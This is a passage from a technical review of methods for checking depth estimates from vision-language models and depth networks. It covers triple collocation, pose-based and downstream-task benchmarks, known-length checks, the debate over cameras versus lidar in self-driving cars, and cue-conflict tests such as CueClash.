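The formula gives the VLM and the stereo camera the same error variances as before, although the VLM's true error variance has grown fivefold. The radar, which hasn't changed, now appears to be by far the worst of the three. The method also estimates the radar's scale as C23 / C12, or 0.96, so the radar seems to read 4% short even though it is correctly calibrated. An engineer who trusted these results would wrongly adjust the radar to match the two instruments that share an error.

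Adding instruments does not remove the problem. Zwieback and colleagues imagine five error-free sensors, and five whose errors are equal and perfectly correlated. In both cases all five sensors always agree, so we cannot tell the two cases apart from the readings. M instruments have M × (M + 1) / 2 unknown error variances and covariances, but comparing the instruments can fix only M × (M − 1) / 2. With three instruments, this leaves three of the six unknowns undetermined, so the usual method assumes that all three error covariances are zero.

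A fourth instrument lets researchers estimate the error shared by one chosen pair of instruments, if they can assume that the errors of the other pairs are independent. *Estimation of error structures in remotely sensed soil* (Gruber, 2016) includes work of this kind on soil moisture. Researchers still have to use their knowledge of the instruments to decide which pair might share errors.

If all three instruments read too long by a constant 20 cm, or by 10%, their covariances don't reveal the error. Triple collocation measures random error well, but it can miss a wrong scale, which is the most common failure of current depth networks. If only the VLM and the stereo camera read 10% too long, the method would show a scale difference between them and the radar, but not which is right.

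### What the method found about winds

Stoffelen compared winds from buoys, a weather forecast model and a satellite radar that estimates wind from the roughness of the sea. His data from March 1995 contained 40,091 triplets, though these came from only 1,465 separate buoy measurements. Many researchers used the buoys as the truth, but for one of the two wind components he estimated that the buoys had the largest typical error, at 2.02 m/s, compared with 1.89 m/s for the satellite and 1.11 m/s for the forecast model.

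The buoys measured their local wind reasonably well, with an error that Stoffelen estimated at only about 1.4 m/s. But a buoy measures the wind at one point, gusts included, while a forecast model describes the average over a large area. For a user who wants that average, local gusts count as error.

The same mismatch arises with depth. A laser beam measures one spot on a crate, a pixel of a time-of-flight camera averages over a patch, and a VLM gives one estimate for the whole crate. If two of the instruments pick up detail that the third cannot, the detail acts like a shared error. Vogelzang and Stoffelen subtract it in their version of the formula, but its size has to be estimated from another source.

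In *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields*, Vandal, Wu and colleagues (2026) used stereo vision to measure wind rather than the depth of a scene. A neural network matched clouds in pictures from two weather satellites. The shift between the two views gives a cloud's height, as disparity gives depth, and the cloud's movement over ten minutes gives the wind. Existing wind products take the height partly from a weather model that later takes in the resulting winds, so the winds and the model depend on each other.

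Vandal and colleagues compared their network with the US weather agency's existing satellite winds and with weather balloons. They left out a reconstruction of past weather because it was built partly from both. The network was about 0.5 m/s more accurate than the agency's satellite winds in the infrared bands that show water vapour, but less accurate in a band that mainly shows cloud tops and the surface.

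The three sources are still not fully independent. The researchers fine-tuned the network on balloon winds, though they excluded the two test months from the training data. Both satellite products also track features in images from the same satellites, so a cloud that doesn't move with the wind could mislead both. Triple collocation would then attribute their shared error to the balloons.

### Judging depth by the camera motion it implies

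Another way to check depth without a depth sensor is to calculate something else from it and compare the result with a measurement. *Depth2Pose* (May 2026) does this with the camera's movement between two photographs.

The procedure starts with two overlapping pictures. Software finds up to 2,048 points that appear in both, and a depth network estimates the depth of each point in each picture separately. Each match therefore gives two estimates of the same point's position in space, one from each camera position. A solver searches for the camera rotation and movement that best align the two sets of points. If the network's estimates make a flat wall bulge in one picture, the two sets do not line up and the calculated movement tends to be wrong.

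The error for a pair is the larger of two angles: the error in the camera's rotation and the error in its direction of travel. The score averages accuracy over all limits up to 10 degrees, with 100 as a perfect result. The reference positions come from a standard program for reconstruction from photographs, so the benchmark can include scenes that are hard to scan. Its developers filmed 12 statues and 12 scenes with trees and shrubs, 1,942 images in all, and also used four existing datasets. Some of the results were:

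| Source of depth | δ1 after alignment, existing datasets | Motion score, existing datasets | Motion score, statues | Motion score, vegetation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoGe-2 | 90.6 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 72.9 |
| UniK3D | 89.1 | 81.3 | 82.7 | 80.0 |
| Pi3 | 87.9 | 82.0 | 86.3 | 76.5 |
| Depth Anything 3, relative version | 73.6 | 70.3 | 54.4 | 75.0 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 60.5 | 56.5 | 51.5 | 69.3 |
| No depth, matched points only | – | 84.0 | 88.8 | 86.3 |
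| Depth calculated from the reference positions | – | 90.7 | 95.8 | 94.5 |

On the existing datasets, the motion score broadly follows δ1, with a rank correlation of 0.88 over the 12 networks in the full results. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between good and poor networks. Among the six networks with the highest δ1, it is only 0.09, and their motion scores are within two points of each other. The paper attributes this to the solver needing accurate depth in only a few parts of the picture. In one example, large errors on a plain ceiling lowered δ1 but hardly affected the estimated motion.

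The models rank differently on the new scenes. On the existing datasets, MoGe-2 has the best motion score and the relative version of Depth Anything 3 is second to last, but on vegetation MoGe-2 ranks below it. A direct depth score on familiar benchmarks would not have predicted this change.

In the most surprising row, a classical solver that used no depth maps beat every network in all three groups of scenes. Part of its lead may come from the reference, which was also calculated from matched image points. Similarly, an old image-matching method came first when Brachmann and colleagues switched to an image-based reference. Accurate depth can still help, since depths calculated from the reference positions gave the best scores. But those depths already contain the answer, so their scores are an upper limit.

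The solver in the table also checks its results with a measure that uses only the image points, so bad depth estimates can go unnoticed. In a stricter version without that measure, MoGe-2's score on the existing datasets dropped from 82.7 to 72.2.

*Depth2Pose* cannot detect a wrong scale. If a network doubles every depth, a 1 m step to the right becomes a 2 m step, but the direction is still correct. *Depth2Pose* also doesn't test regions where the software finds no matches, so a network could place a mirror or a blank wall at any distance without lowering its score.

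### Judging depth by how useful it is

In *BenchDepth*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) evaluate depth estimates less directly. They gave the depth maps of eight networks to systems that perform five other tasks, and recorded whether those systems improved. They did this because the usual alignment of predictions with reference depths can favour some kinds of network, for instance because a few large errors distort the fit. None of the five tasks uses that alignment.

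The first task fills in a depth map from a few sensor readings. The second matches stereo pictures, the third draws a room from a new viewpoint, and the fourth builds a 3D map from a video. For these four, Li and colleagues trained the receiving system on each network's depth maps. The last task asks VLMs questions about space. The table gives the average improvement over the same system without the depth maps:

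| Network | Output | Filling in depth | Stereo matching | New viewpoints | 3D mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2, relative version | Relative | +9.3% | +5.8% | +4.2% | +10.0% |
| MiDaS | Relative | +3.1% | −3.1% | +5.2% | +2.3% |
| UniDepth | Metric | +3.0% | −3.7% | −0.1% | +7.1% |
| Metric3D-v2 | Metric | −0.4% | −1.7% | −0.1% | Excluded, trained on the test data |

The overall winner, the relative version of Depth Anything V2, doesn't output depth in metres. It can still win because the receiving system gets its scale elsewhere, such as from the sensor readings or the known distance between two lenses. The receiving system also learns during training how to use a particular network's maps, so if a network halved every depth, the system could learn to double them. A good result therefore means that the maps contain useful information about the scene, not that their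 values are correct.

Li and colleagues did not calculate how closely their rankings match direct depth scores, but the results for Metric3D-v2 suggest that the match can be poor. It predicted structure better than any other network in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, yet it slightly worsened performance on all three of Li and colleagues' tasks. The camera settings may explain some of this difference, because Jiang and colleagues supplied the true intrinsics and Li and colleagues used default values.

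The mapping task has a more serious weakness. Its test rooms are computer-generated, so Li and colleagues could also supply the exact depth of every pixel. Averaged over the eight rooms, the accuracy error was higher with exact depth (4.86) than with estimates from a network called GenPercept (4.46), so the task can't rank networks by how accurate their depth estimates are. The ranking is also uncertain, because a plain average of the published room-by-room improvements gives GenPercept 12.6% and Depth Anything V2 6.3%, which would reverse their order.

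The VLM task revealed little about depth because the models barely benefited from the depth maps. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and SpatialBot, a small open model trained with depth maps. GPT-4o answered 64.7% of questions about position correctly without a depth map and between 57.8% and 64.7% with one. In one case it misread the map but still answered correctly. Its scores on questions about size and reach rose with most of the maps, but SpatialBot's hardly did. If a model doesn't use a depth map, errors in the map can't affect its answers, so the test can't detect them.

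### Known lengths and known movements

Checking scale needs at least one real length. This can be the size of an object instead of its distance, because the pinhole relation connects the two:

implied length = length in the image × estimated depth / focal length

A 2 m board facing the camera from 5 m away spans 400 pixels if the focal length is 1,000 pixels. If the model gives the board's depth as 5.5 m, the implied length is 400 × 5.5 / 1,000 = 2.2 m. The board is 2 m long, so we can tell that the depth is 10% too large without measuring the distance to the board.

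The check works only if the focal length is correct. If the software wrongly uses 1,100 pixels, the implied length is 400 × 5.5 / 1,100 = 2 m, and the faulty depth passes. An engineer can rule this out by measuring the distance to one board directly.

The direction of the board also matters. A model might add 0.5 m to every distance. If a 2 m board lies along the camera's line of sight from 5 m to 7 m, the model places its ends at 5.5 m and 7.5 m, and the implied length is still exactly 2 m. If the board faces the camera, the implied length is wrong, at 2.2 m when the board is 5 m away and 2.1 m when it is 10 m away. Comparing camera-facing boards at several distances can therefore distinguish a constant offset from a wrong scale, which gives the same percentage error at every distance.

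A known camera movement works in a similar way. The engineer drives the warehouse robot exactly 1 m straight towards a shelf and asks for the distance before and after:

| Model | Distance before | Distance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6.0 m | 5.0 m | 1.0 m |
| 10% too long | 6.6 m | 5.5 m | 1.1 m |
| 0.5 m too long | 6.5 m | 5.5 m | 1.0 m |
| Always answers 2 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 0 m |

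The robot's movement reveals the wrong scale and the habitual answer, but not the constant offset. It also provides the check on absolute scale that *Depth2Pose* lacks, because a network that doubles every depth would turn the robot's 1 m movement into 2 m.

The spread of repeated readings of a single object measures a sensor's noise but not its constant error. In *Depth map estimation methodology for detecting free-obstacle navigation areas* (2019), researchers pointed a stereo camera and a laser rangefinder at a fixed object 4 m away and took 150 readings with each. They used the spread to decide how far to trust each sensor, and the laser's readings varied much less. To find a constant error, they would have had to compare each sensor's average reading with the actual distance of 4 m.

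One board is enough to find an error that affects every picture equally. But some networks overestimate one scene and underestimate the next, as MoGe-2 did on the HAMMER tabletops. For these networks, the engineer needs a known length in each kind of scene where the robot will work.

### Should a car carry more than cameras?

Companies that build self-driving cars disagree about whether a car needs more than one kind of sensor. The system that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, presented in August 2024 uses three kinds: 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Waymo argues that each kind makes up for the others' weaknesses. Cameras can read signs and traffic lights but need enough light, lidar measures distance directly and works in the dark, and radar works better in fog and rain and also measures speed.

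Tesla began dropping radar from new cars in 2021 and relies on cameras. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argues that people drive by sight and that roads are built for it. In August 2025 he wrote on X that lidar and radar make driving less safe, because when they disagree with the cameras the car has to choose which data to use. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI team at the time, gave the example of radar, which measures height poorly and so can report a bridge over the road as a stationary obstacle and contribute to needless braking.

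Whether a second sensor helps depends on how the car combines the readings. If the errors are independent and neither sensor is wrong on average, the best combination weights each reading by the inverse of its error variance. The result has this error variance:

combined error variance = 1 / (1 / variance 1 + 1 / variance 2)

For variances of 0.04 and 0.25 this is 0.034, so even a much worse sensor improves the estimate slightly. A plain average of the same two readings has a variance of (0.04 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.073, which is worse than the better sensor alone. Musk's claim can therefore be true of a car that uses wrong estimates of its sensors' reliability, but it doesn't hold for two sensors in general.

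Deciding when to brake involves a trade-off between missed obstacles and false alarms that averages don't capture. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and each raise a false alarm on one in 1,000 empty stretches of road. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle misses one in a million if the misses are independent, but it has about twice as many false alarms as it would with one sensor. The misses are not independent in conditions such as thick fog, which can blind both sensors at once. Disagreement between the sensors is also a sign that something is wrong, and a camera-only system gets no such sign if it makes the same mistake in every view.

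In October 2024 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four reported crashes in reduced visibility, from conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, was on in all four, and one crash killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to examine whether the system can detect when reduced visibility limits its cameras and respond properly. Opening an investigation is not a finding of fault, and without a matching count for cars with lidar, the four crashes can't show how much a second sensor would have helped. Comparing Waymo's and Tesla's overall crash rates can't show this either, because the companies also differ in their software, their routes and whether a human driver supervises.

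### A sensor for testing and a sensor in use

A company can use lidar to check its cameras without installing it in the cars it sells. Luminar, a lidar manufacturer, reported that Tesla was its largest lidar customer in the first quarter of 2024, although Tesla's production cars don't have lidar.

*Pixel-Accurate Depth Evaluation in Realistic Driving Scenarios* (2019) compares a research car's stereo camera and rotating lidar with a Leica survey scanner that stood outside the car. The scanner's range error was 1.2 mm plus 10 millionths of the distance, or 2.2 mm at 100 m. The researchers used black and white targets at known positions to align the scans with the cameras. Testing the car's lidar as well as its camera avoids the assumption that lidar is always right. The scans covered only static scenes, so they could not provide a reference for a pedestrian stepping into the road.

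Such a test supports claims only about conditions like those in the test. If a camera model passes 3,000 independent scenes without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. A car that meets 10,000 similar scenes in a year could still fail in up to about ten of them on average. The result also does not cover scenes of another kind, or a lens that gets dirty or shifts in its mount after the test. Fog is a particular problem because it can also disturb the lidar that supplies the reference.

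A second sensor on board can reveal some of these failures as they happen, but it doesn't improve the camera model's own estimates. The car may stop in time because of its lidar even though its camera model places the pedestrian 10 m too far away. The safe stop is therefore no evidence that the camera model is grounded.

Measured depth can also help people directly. Gutierrez Maquilon, Hueber and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth Depth in Vision Language Models*, studied this in a simulated emergency where a robot explored an office full of toxic smoke. Participants watched the robot's video in a mixed-reality headset and estimated the distances to a victim and an exit window. They did this with the video alone, with a VLM that had no depth information, and with a VLM that received distances from the robot's depth camera. In the last case, a detector found the objects, the depth camera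 measured their distances, and the VLM put the result into a sentence such as "The person is approximately 2.93m away."

The measured distances made the participants' estimates more accurate and consistent without adding to their workload. The VLM without depth, which had to guess distances, made the estimates slightly worse than the video alone did and increased the workload. The benefit of the version with depth came from the depth camera, whose number the VLM only had to repeat. Real smoke can scatter a depth camera's infrared light, so the simulation result may not hold in a burning building.

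## Testing what evidence a model uses by changing its input

The crate on the shelf exposed the warehouse model because it broke a link between position in the picture and distance that had held for weeks. Ordinary photographs seldom break such links. In CV-Bench, a common test of VLMs, the model must say which of two marked objects is closer to the camera in 600 pictures. Dan (2026) found in *CueClash* that the closer object is the one whose box reaches lower in the frame in 85% of them. A program could therefore score 85% by comparing two pixel rows, without estimating depth. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, scored 70% when Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested it for *Why Far Looks Up*.

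Researchers test whether a model's score depends on such a cue by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes when it should and only then.

### Removing the picture

Bhat and Yamasaki's count of repeated answers suggested that some models largely give default answers. A more direct check is to ask the questions without the picture. Grange and Glantz did this with Qwen3.5-4B on questions about indoor scans. For distances in metres, the model scored 0.46 with the video frames and 0.29 without them, so the frames helped, but it could get more than half of its score without them. For directions, it got 26% right with the frames and 28% without them, while random guessing would have got 29%.

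A question-only score shows how much of a result is possible without the image. It doesn't prove that a model ignores the image when given one, since the model could be using the image to reach the same answer.

Such a score can also be too low, because it covers only what a model already knows. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish two ways to answer without the picture. A model can use general knowledge, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, or a pattern in the benchmark itself. In CV-Bench's depth questions, for example, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 that mention one. A model could learn this pattern from similar questions without learning anything about depth.

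To measure the second kind, Brown and colleagues divided each benchmark's questions into five parts. They trained a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers in four parts and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until every question had served as a test. The scores are out of 100:

| Benchmark | Main content | Text-only score before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
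| VSI-Bench | Space in indoor videos | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | Position, counting and depth in images | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| VideoMME | General questions about videos | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMStar | Questions chosen to require the image | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU | University-level subjects | 34.2 | 33.6 |

Before training, VSI-Bench looked as hard to answer without visual input as MMStar, but training raised the text-only model's score by 18 points on VSI-Bench and only 5 on MMStar. Generating VSI-Bench's questions from templates had left patterns in them that testing a text-only model without this training didn't reveal.

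These gains describe the benchmark, not any VLM's actual score, because a model under evaluation should never see the test answers. But developers often train VLMs on questions from the same templates. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a small open model, on 10,000 such questions about other scenes. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so the first gain is weak evidence that the model's spatial ability improved.

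They then removed the 54% of questions that were easiest to predict from answer statistics. The trained model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video, but only from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. The shorter benchmark therefore better shows whether a model uses the video, but it also has a different mix of questions. For instance, it lost 86% of the medium-difficulty direction questions and only 2% of the easy ones.

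### What a size estimate depends on

Questions about an object's real size are useful for testing what evidence a model uses, because one picture from an unknown camera doesn't determine the answer. The model has to combine imperfect clues, which researchers can remove one at a time. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open VLMs questions such as "How tall is this microwave?" For 331 of the questions, they used a tape measure to measure the objects in 70 cluttered scenes. Another 10,482 came from Objectron, a collection of videos of everyday objects labeled with 3D boxes.

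The table gives the share of answers within 10% of the true size:

| Who answered | Picture | Cluttered scenes | Objectron |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Yes | 39.3% | – |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | No | 36.9% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Yes | 30.8% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | No | 24.8% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Yes | 30.8% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | No | 20.8% | 22.5% |

In the cluttered scenes, ChatGPT 5.5 did better from the wording alone than any of the 12 open models did with the picture. This comparison is affected by differences in the models' general knowledge as well as by the value of the picture. It is fairer to compare each open model's scores with and without the picture, which added 6 points for Qwen3.5-397B and 10 for Qwen3-VL-235B. Meivar and colleagues didn't give ChatGPT 5.5 the pictures, so we can't tell from their study how much the pictures would have helped it.

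How an evaluator removes the image also affects the score. Qwen3.5-397B scored 30.3% on Objectron when Meivar and colleagues sent it no image, but only 1.2% when they sent a plain grey one. An evaluator who used only the grey image would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing about the usual sizes of things.

They then altered parts of the photographs of the cluttered scenes and compared each model's accuracy on matched versions:

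| Change | Clue it tests | Result for the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Show only the object, or only a random patch of equal area | The object's appearance | The object gave reliably better answers in 6 |
| Show a different object from the same photograph | Which object it is | Accuracy fell reliably in 8 |
| Add a 50-pixel border of surroundings to the object | Things next to it | Accuracy rose reliably in 5 |
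| Enlarge or shrink the object on a grey background | Apparent size | No model changed its estimates in proportion |
| Bend the picture as a distorting lens does | Perspective and layout | Accuracy fell reliably in both directions of bending in 1 |

Qwen3-VL-235B got 33% right when shown only the object, 31% when shown the whole photograph, and 11% when shown the wrong object. It evidently recognised the object and recalled a typical size, and the rest of the scene did not measurably improve its accuracy.

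The results for apparent size and perspective are harder to interpret. The enlarged object was 2.33 times as big in the picture as the shrunken one, but an object on a plain grey background could be at any distance, so keeping the same estimate is sensible. The test shows that the models don't convert pixels straight into centimetres, but not whether they would use apparent size in a full scene. Similarly, a model may be unaffected by bent lines because it never uses perspective, or because it tolerates mild distortion.

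Meivar and colleagues also trained three of the smaller models on Objectron's questions, which raised accuracy in the cluttered scenes by 2 to 12 points. When they repeated the alterations, the trained models were no more sensitive to apparent size or perspective than before, so the improvement came from other sources, mainly recognising objects, using nearby context and recalling typical sizes.

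### Moving a car without resizing it

The cleanest way to find out whether a network uses a cue is to vary that cue and hold the others constant. In 2019, van Dijk and de Croon did this with MonoDepth, a depth network for driving scenes trained on stereo image pairs instead of measured depths. They cut cars out of some KITTI photographs and pasted them onto empty stretches of road in others.

If a car moves from 10 m to 20 m away, its height in the picture halves, and so does the distance of its tyres below the horizon. van Dijk and de Croon changed both together, then only the position, then only the size:

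| What changed | MonoDepth's estimate |
|---|---|
| Position and size | Close to the intended distance |
| Position only | Slightly too far, with more scatter |
| Size only | No change in distance |

MonoDepth therefore relied mainly on vertical position. On a flat road this works for vehicles of any size, but it depends on the camera's angle, which changes whenever the car brakes or goes over a bump.

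Van Dijk and de Croon tested whether MonoDepth accounts for camera tilt by cropping its input images at different heights, which imitates tilting the camera by two or three degrees. The horizon implied by MonoDepth's depth map moved only 71% as far as it should have. Suppose the image shifts by 10 pixels and the network accounts for 7 of them. For a car whose tyres are 40 pixels below the horizon, the remaining 3 pixels make the estimated distance about 7% too short or 8% too long, depending on the direction of the shift. For a more distant car, with tyres only 10 pixels below the horizon, the estimate is about 23% too short or 43% too long.

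They also pasted a refrigerator and a dog onto the road. MonoDepth did not reliably detect them and filled their place in the depth map with flat road. It could handle unfamiliar kinds of objects only if they had a strong edge where they met the ground. A test on ordinary KITTI pictures, which contain mostly cars, lorries and pedestrians, would not have revealed this. The experiment covers one early network, and later ones may combine cues differently.

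### Higher in the frame, farther away

VLMs show a similar bias. Min and colleagues sorted the depth questions in two benchmarks by whether the farther object was higher in the picture. In EmbSpatial-Bench, a set of questions about indoor scenes, the farther object was higher in 81% of cases, lower in 11%, and at nearly the same height as the nearer one in the rest. They tested only open models, and all did worse when the farther object was lower.

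Those pictures might also be harder for other reasons, such as partly hidden objects. Min and colleagues therefore rendered a corridor that looks the same along its floor, walls and ceiling. They placed two objects at fixed depths and moved each through 16 positions around the corridor, which gives 256 arrangements with the same correct answer. On the ceiling, the farther object is the lower one. For the corridor they scored the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so 0.50 is a coin toss:

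| Model | EmbSpatial, farther object higher | EmbSpatial, farther object lower | Corridor, farther object higher | Corridor, farther object lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55% | 33% | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49% | 27% | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 87% | 60% | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73% | 42% | 0.95 | 0.88 |

In the corridor, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored below chance when the cue was misleading, which is good evidence that it followed the cue. NVILA's small difference means little because the model was guessing in both cases. The cue affected Qwen3-VL-235B much less in the corridor than in the photographs, so some of its difficulty with the photographs probably had other causes.

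More training on spatial questions did not always help. After training on two million such questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved from 55% to 61% on the EmbSpatial questions where the cue was right but fell from 33% to 24% on those where it was wrong. Its average score rose because the first group is much larger, even though the model came to depend more on the cue. The same training improved NVILA on both groups.

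Another experiment kept the pixels the same and changed only the model's information about their position. A VLM cuts a picture into patches and gives each one a code for its row and column. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) describes reversing the row codes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as if the top patches came from the bottom. This mainly changed answers that had matched the rule "higher means farther". The evidence depends on comparing this result with the effect of reversing the column codes, and the paper acknowledges that the two reversals may disrupt the picture to different degrees.

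Apparent size can mislead models too, as Zou and Marttinen (2026) found with eleven VLMs in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*.

### A cue that is right half the time

Dan, a researcher at Scale AI, extended this kind of test to proprietary models and to other spatial relations in *CueClash*, published in November 2026. Each picture shows four to eight cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on a grey floor. Their sizes don't depend on their shapes, so knowing how large things usually are is no help. The model reads a statement about the scene and answers true or false. There are five relations, each with a cue that someone might read straight off the picture:

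| Relation | True in the scene if | Cue in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Closer | A's centre has a smaller depth than B's | A covers more pixels |
| Taller | A is taller than B | A is taller in pixels |
| Touching | A and B are less than 0.02 units apart | Their visible outlines come within 3 pixels |
| Between | C lies nearly on the line from A to B on the floor | C lies nearly on that line in the picture |
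| Fits | The gap between B and C is at least as wide as A | The gap is at least as wide as A in pixels |

In randomly arranged scenes, the cues for the last four relations agree with the truth on 82% to 99% of possible statements. Dan built scenes in which the cue is wrong until each cue was right on exactly half of the statements. A model that only reads the cue then scores 50%. The measure of how far the answers follow the picture is:

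shortcut gap = accuracy when the cue is right − accuracy when the cue is wrong

In the medium-difficulty set, GPT-5.5 was right on 96% of statements when the cue was right and 61% when it was wrong, a gap of 35 percentage points. The cue was right for half of the statements. The model's answers agreed with the cue on 96% of that half and 39% of the other, or 67.5% overall, whereas an unbiased model would agree with it on 50%.

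One picture shows a pink cube nearer the camera than the gap between a purple cylinder and an orange sphere. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash judged a statement about whether the cube could pass through the gap. In the picture, the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap only 60. Measured on the floor, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap 1.85, so the cube fits easily. The gap looks narrow because it is farther away and the camera sees it at a slant. All three models answered that the cube doesn't fit. When Dan added a map of the same scene from above, all three answered that it does.

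Dan ran these three models at their low reasoning setting. Each set has 600 statements, and the results for the medium set were:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap, all relations | Gap without touching and between | Gap for fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7% | +21 | +12 | +32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.5% | +35 | +27 | +65 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 81.7% | +25 | +21 | +45 |

Across the easy, medium and hard sets, the overall gaps ranged from +18 to +37 points. Grok 4.7 behaved similarly, with +31 to +33.

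Two relations make the overall figure harder to interpret. For "touching", whenever two objects touched but the cue suggested they didn't, a third object hid the point of contact. Claude Opus 5.5 got only 10% of these right, and the picture may not contain enough information to do better. For "between", the false statements with a misleading cue were all fairly close to the borderline, so a model would get them wrong if it used the word a little more loosely than Dan does. Without these two relations, the gaps were +7 to +29 points.

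For "closer", the gap was between −2 and 0, so there is no sign that the three models judge depth by the number of pixels an object covers. They usually identify the nearer of two objects correctly. Their main difficulty is comparing the widths of objects at different depths.

### Does a gap prove that the model follows the cue?

A model might estimate the layout imprecisely without using the cue. If the statements with a misleading cue were also harder, because objects were partly hidden or nearly equal in size, this model would do worse on them and still show a gap. Dan raises this objection and answers it in two ways.

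He first adjusted statistically for how close each statement was to the borderline, how much of the objects was hidden, how cluttered the scene was, and other measures of difficulty. For "fits" in the medium set, the remaining gaps were +24 points for Claude Opus 5.5, +56 for GPT-5.5 and +29 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, all clearly above zero. On the easy set, the results for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini were compatible with no gap. Adjustment can't remove the effect of difficulty that nobody measured.

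The other reply is to give the model the layout and see whether the gap disappears. It does, so the misleading statements aren't simply harder to reason about, though they could still be harder to check visually.

The pattern of errors gives a further clue. Dan wrote a simple program that allows for distance, by scaling each width according to how far below the horizon it appears, but not for slant. He then split the "fits" statements with a misleading cue into two groups of 30:

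| Who answered | Object fits but looks too wide | Object doesn't fit but looks narrow enough |
|---|---|---|
| Program that allows for distance | 3% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 57% | 43% |

In the second group, correcting for distance is enough to get nearly every answer right. GPT-5.5 and Gemini scored no better than chance, as they would if they compared the widths without that correction. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly made the correction and lost more marks on gaps seen at a slant, where the program also fails. The same kind of shortfall can therefore come from different faults.

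More reasoning also changes the result. At the high reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5.5's gap for "fits" fell from +32 to +10 points, and GPT-5.5's accuracy when the cue was wrong rose from 33% to 57%. A measured gap therefore applies to a model at a particular reasoning setting.

### Maps drawn from the picture

Dan also asked the models to map every object's position on the floor as seen from above. These maps show what layout a model can report without relying on true-or-false questions. The models mostly put the objects in the right order of depth but placed them too close together from front to back.

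To measure the squeezing, take the spread of the objects in depth divided by their spread in width, and divide this by the same ratio for the true scene. An undistorted map has a value of 1. Call the value for the model's map m. For comparison, c is the value for a map made by copying positions straight from the picture. The *constancy index*, which the psychologist Robert Thouless introduced in 1931, is:

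constancy index = ln(m / c) / ln(1 / c)

A copy of the picture scores 0 and an accurate map scores 1. In a typical medium scene, c is 0.61. A map with m = 0.83 then scores ln(0.83 / 0.61) / ln(1 / 0.61), or about 0.62, so it has undone roughly three fifths of the squeezing on a logarithmic scale. The median scores were:

| Model | Medium set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
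| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.01 | 0.12 |

GPT-5.5's maps kept about as little depth as a copy of the picture would. Gemini scored low for a different reason. Comparing scenes with different amounts of squeezing showed that it corrected for perspective nearly as well as Claude Opus 5.5 but then shrank all depths by a further 22%, an error that stretching every depth by the same factor would fix.

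People also correct only part of the way. When they judge the shapes of objects on the ground with one eye, their answers fall about midway between the shape in the eye's image and the true shape, an index near 0.5. A person could therefore show a shortcut gap too, so a gap alone doesn't mean that an observer has no sense of depth. But Dan read that value off a graph in an earlier study of real scenes, and nobody has yet judged the *CueClash* pictures. Claude Opus 5.5's similar score therefore doesn't show that it would match people on the same pictures.

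Among the "fits" statements with a misleading cue, a wrong map was only weakly related to a wrong answer, so the squeezed layout may accompany the errors without causing them.

### Back to photographs

Dan returned to CV-Bench to see whether the problem also occurs outside simple rendered scenes. For the depth questions, he compared accuracy when the lower object was the closer one with accuracy on the 88 pictures where it was the farther one. For the distance questions, which ask which of two objects is nearer to a third, the cue was distance in pixels, and it was wrong on 119 pictures:

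| Model | Depth accuracy | Depth gap | Distance accuracy | Distance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.2% | +10 | 95.3% | +19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.0% | +18 | 90.3% | +48 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.7% | +22 | 91.7% | +28 |

Most of the models' errors came from the few pictures with a misleading cue. GPT-5.5, for example, got 90% of the distance questions right overall but only about half of those where the cue was wrong. An average over ordinary pictures hides this weakness because misleading cues are uncommon in them. Dan didn't adjust these results for difficulty, so they give an upper limit on the cue's influence.

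He also rendered objects on pedestals, where the lower object can be the farther one. Of the 16 statements with a misleading cue, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 got all 16 right and Gemini got 15. Unlike Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which seemed to do so in the corridor, these models don't simply treat the higher object as farther away. Their errors in the photographs may come from scenes where it is hard to see what the objects are standing on.

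### Replacing estimates with measured values

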